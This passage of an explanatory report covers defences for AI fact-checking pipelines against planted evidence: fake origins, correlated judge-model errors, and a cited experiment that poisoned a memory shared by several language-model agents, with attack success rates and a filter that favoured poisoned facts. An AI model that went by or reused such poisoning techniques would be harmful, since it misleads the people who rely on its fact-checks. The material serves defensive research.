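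Covariance intersection is an established, cautious method for combining numerical estimates without overstating certainty, whatever the correlation between them. When two estimates are equally accurate, the combined estimate is no more certain than either alone. Applied to news, the same caution would prevent copies of a report from adding confidence, but it would also prevent two honest witnesses from adding any if nobody had recorded that they were independent.

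An attacker can also fake where evidence came from. The fabricated page could cite an inspection report that doesn't exist, or the attacker could publish two unconnected accounts that would appear as two origins. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* acknowledges that attackers can keep adding origins unless something limits who can create them, such as verified identities, trusted devices or institutional control. In Tarnbeck, such a limit would favour the regulator's record but also exclude an anonymous employee who was telling the truth.

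The sources of some evidence are kept secret for good reasons. A journalist may need to show that two reports came from different people without naming either. In principle, the journalist could do this with cryptography, by committing to a hidden list of sources for each report and proving that the lists have no entry in common. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* leaves the details to later work. The proof would cover only the sources the journalist had listed, so it would miss a shared source left off either list.

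Even complete and honest records can leave common causes of error hidden. Two laboratories could test Tarnbeck's water separately and both get a false reading because the supplier sent them the same faulty test kits. Neither report derives from the other, so the graph would show two origins unless someone had included the kits. Kohli found that judge models also share errors, and the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Recording which model read which document would not reveal these shared errors, because they come from similarities between the models.

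### Tests under attack

None of these defences appears to have been tested against planted evidence in a complete fact-checking pipeline, since each published test leaves out either the attacker or the fact-checker.

| Defence | What the test used | Planted falsehoods? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-origin rule | 24 hand-written cases about an agent's memory | Yes, written by hand |
| Provenance Gate | Language models analysing suspicious programs | Yes |
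| Discount for shared ancestry | Synthetic company memos | No |
| Source-credibility checks | Real fact-checking claims with conflicting pages | No |

The gate has the strongest result against an attacker, and the credibility study most closely resembles ordinary fact-checking. Signed credentials are further from being tested in ordinary fact-checking, because a fact-checker can use them only when publishers attach them and later copies preserve them.

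In a related experiment, reported in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) did poison a memory shared by several language-model agents in a debate. They removed five features of the memory one at a time, and only one, the way it handled contradictions, met the standard they had set in advance. When the memory resolved each conflict and returned a single fact, the attack succeeded on 22 of 122 poisoned items. When it gave the agents the ranked set of conflicting facts instead, the attack succeeded on 7, at the same cost. For Tarnbeck, this favours showing the judge model both the regulator's record and the story it contradicts, each labelled with its origin, over letting an earlier step choose between them.

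The same study shows a risk in filters that check new statements against what a system already has on record. One such filter gave higher scores to facts about people and things already in the memory. All of the poisoned facts met that condition, but only 53% of the correct ones did. The filter therefore rated a poisoned fact about familiar names above a correct one that mentioned a person or thing not yet in the memory.
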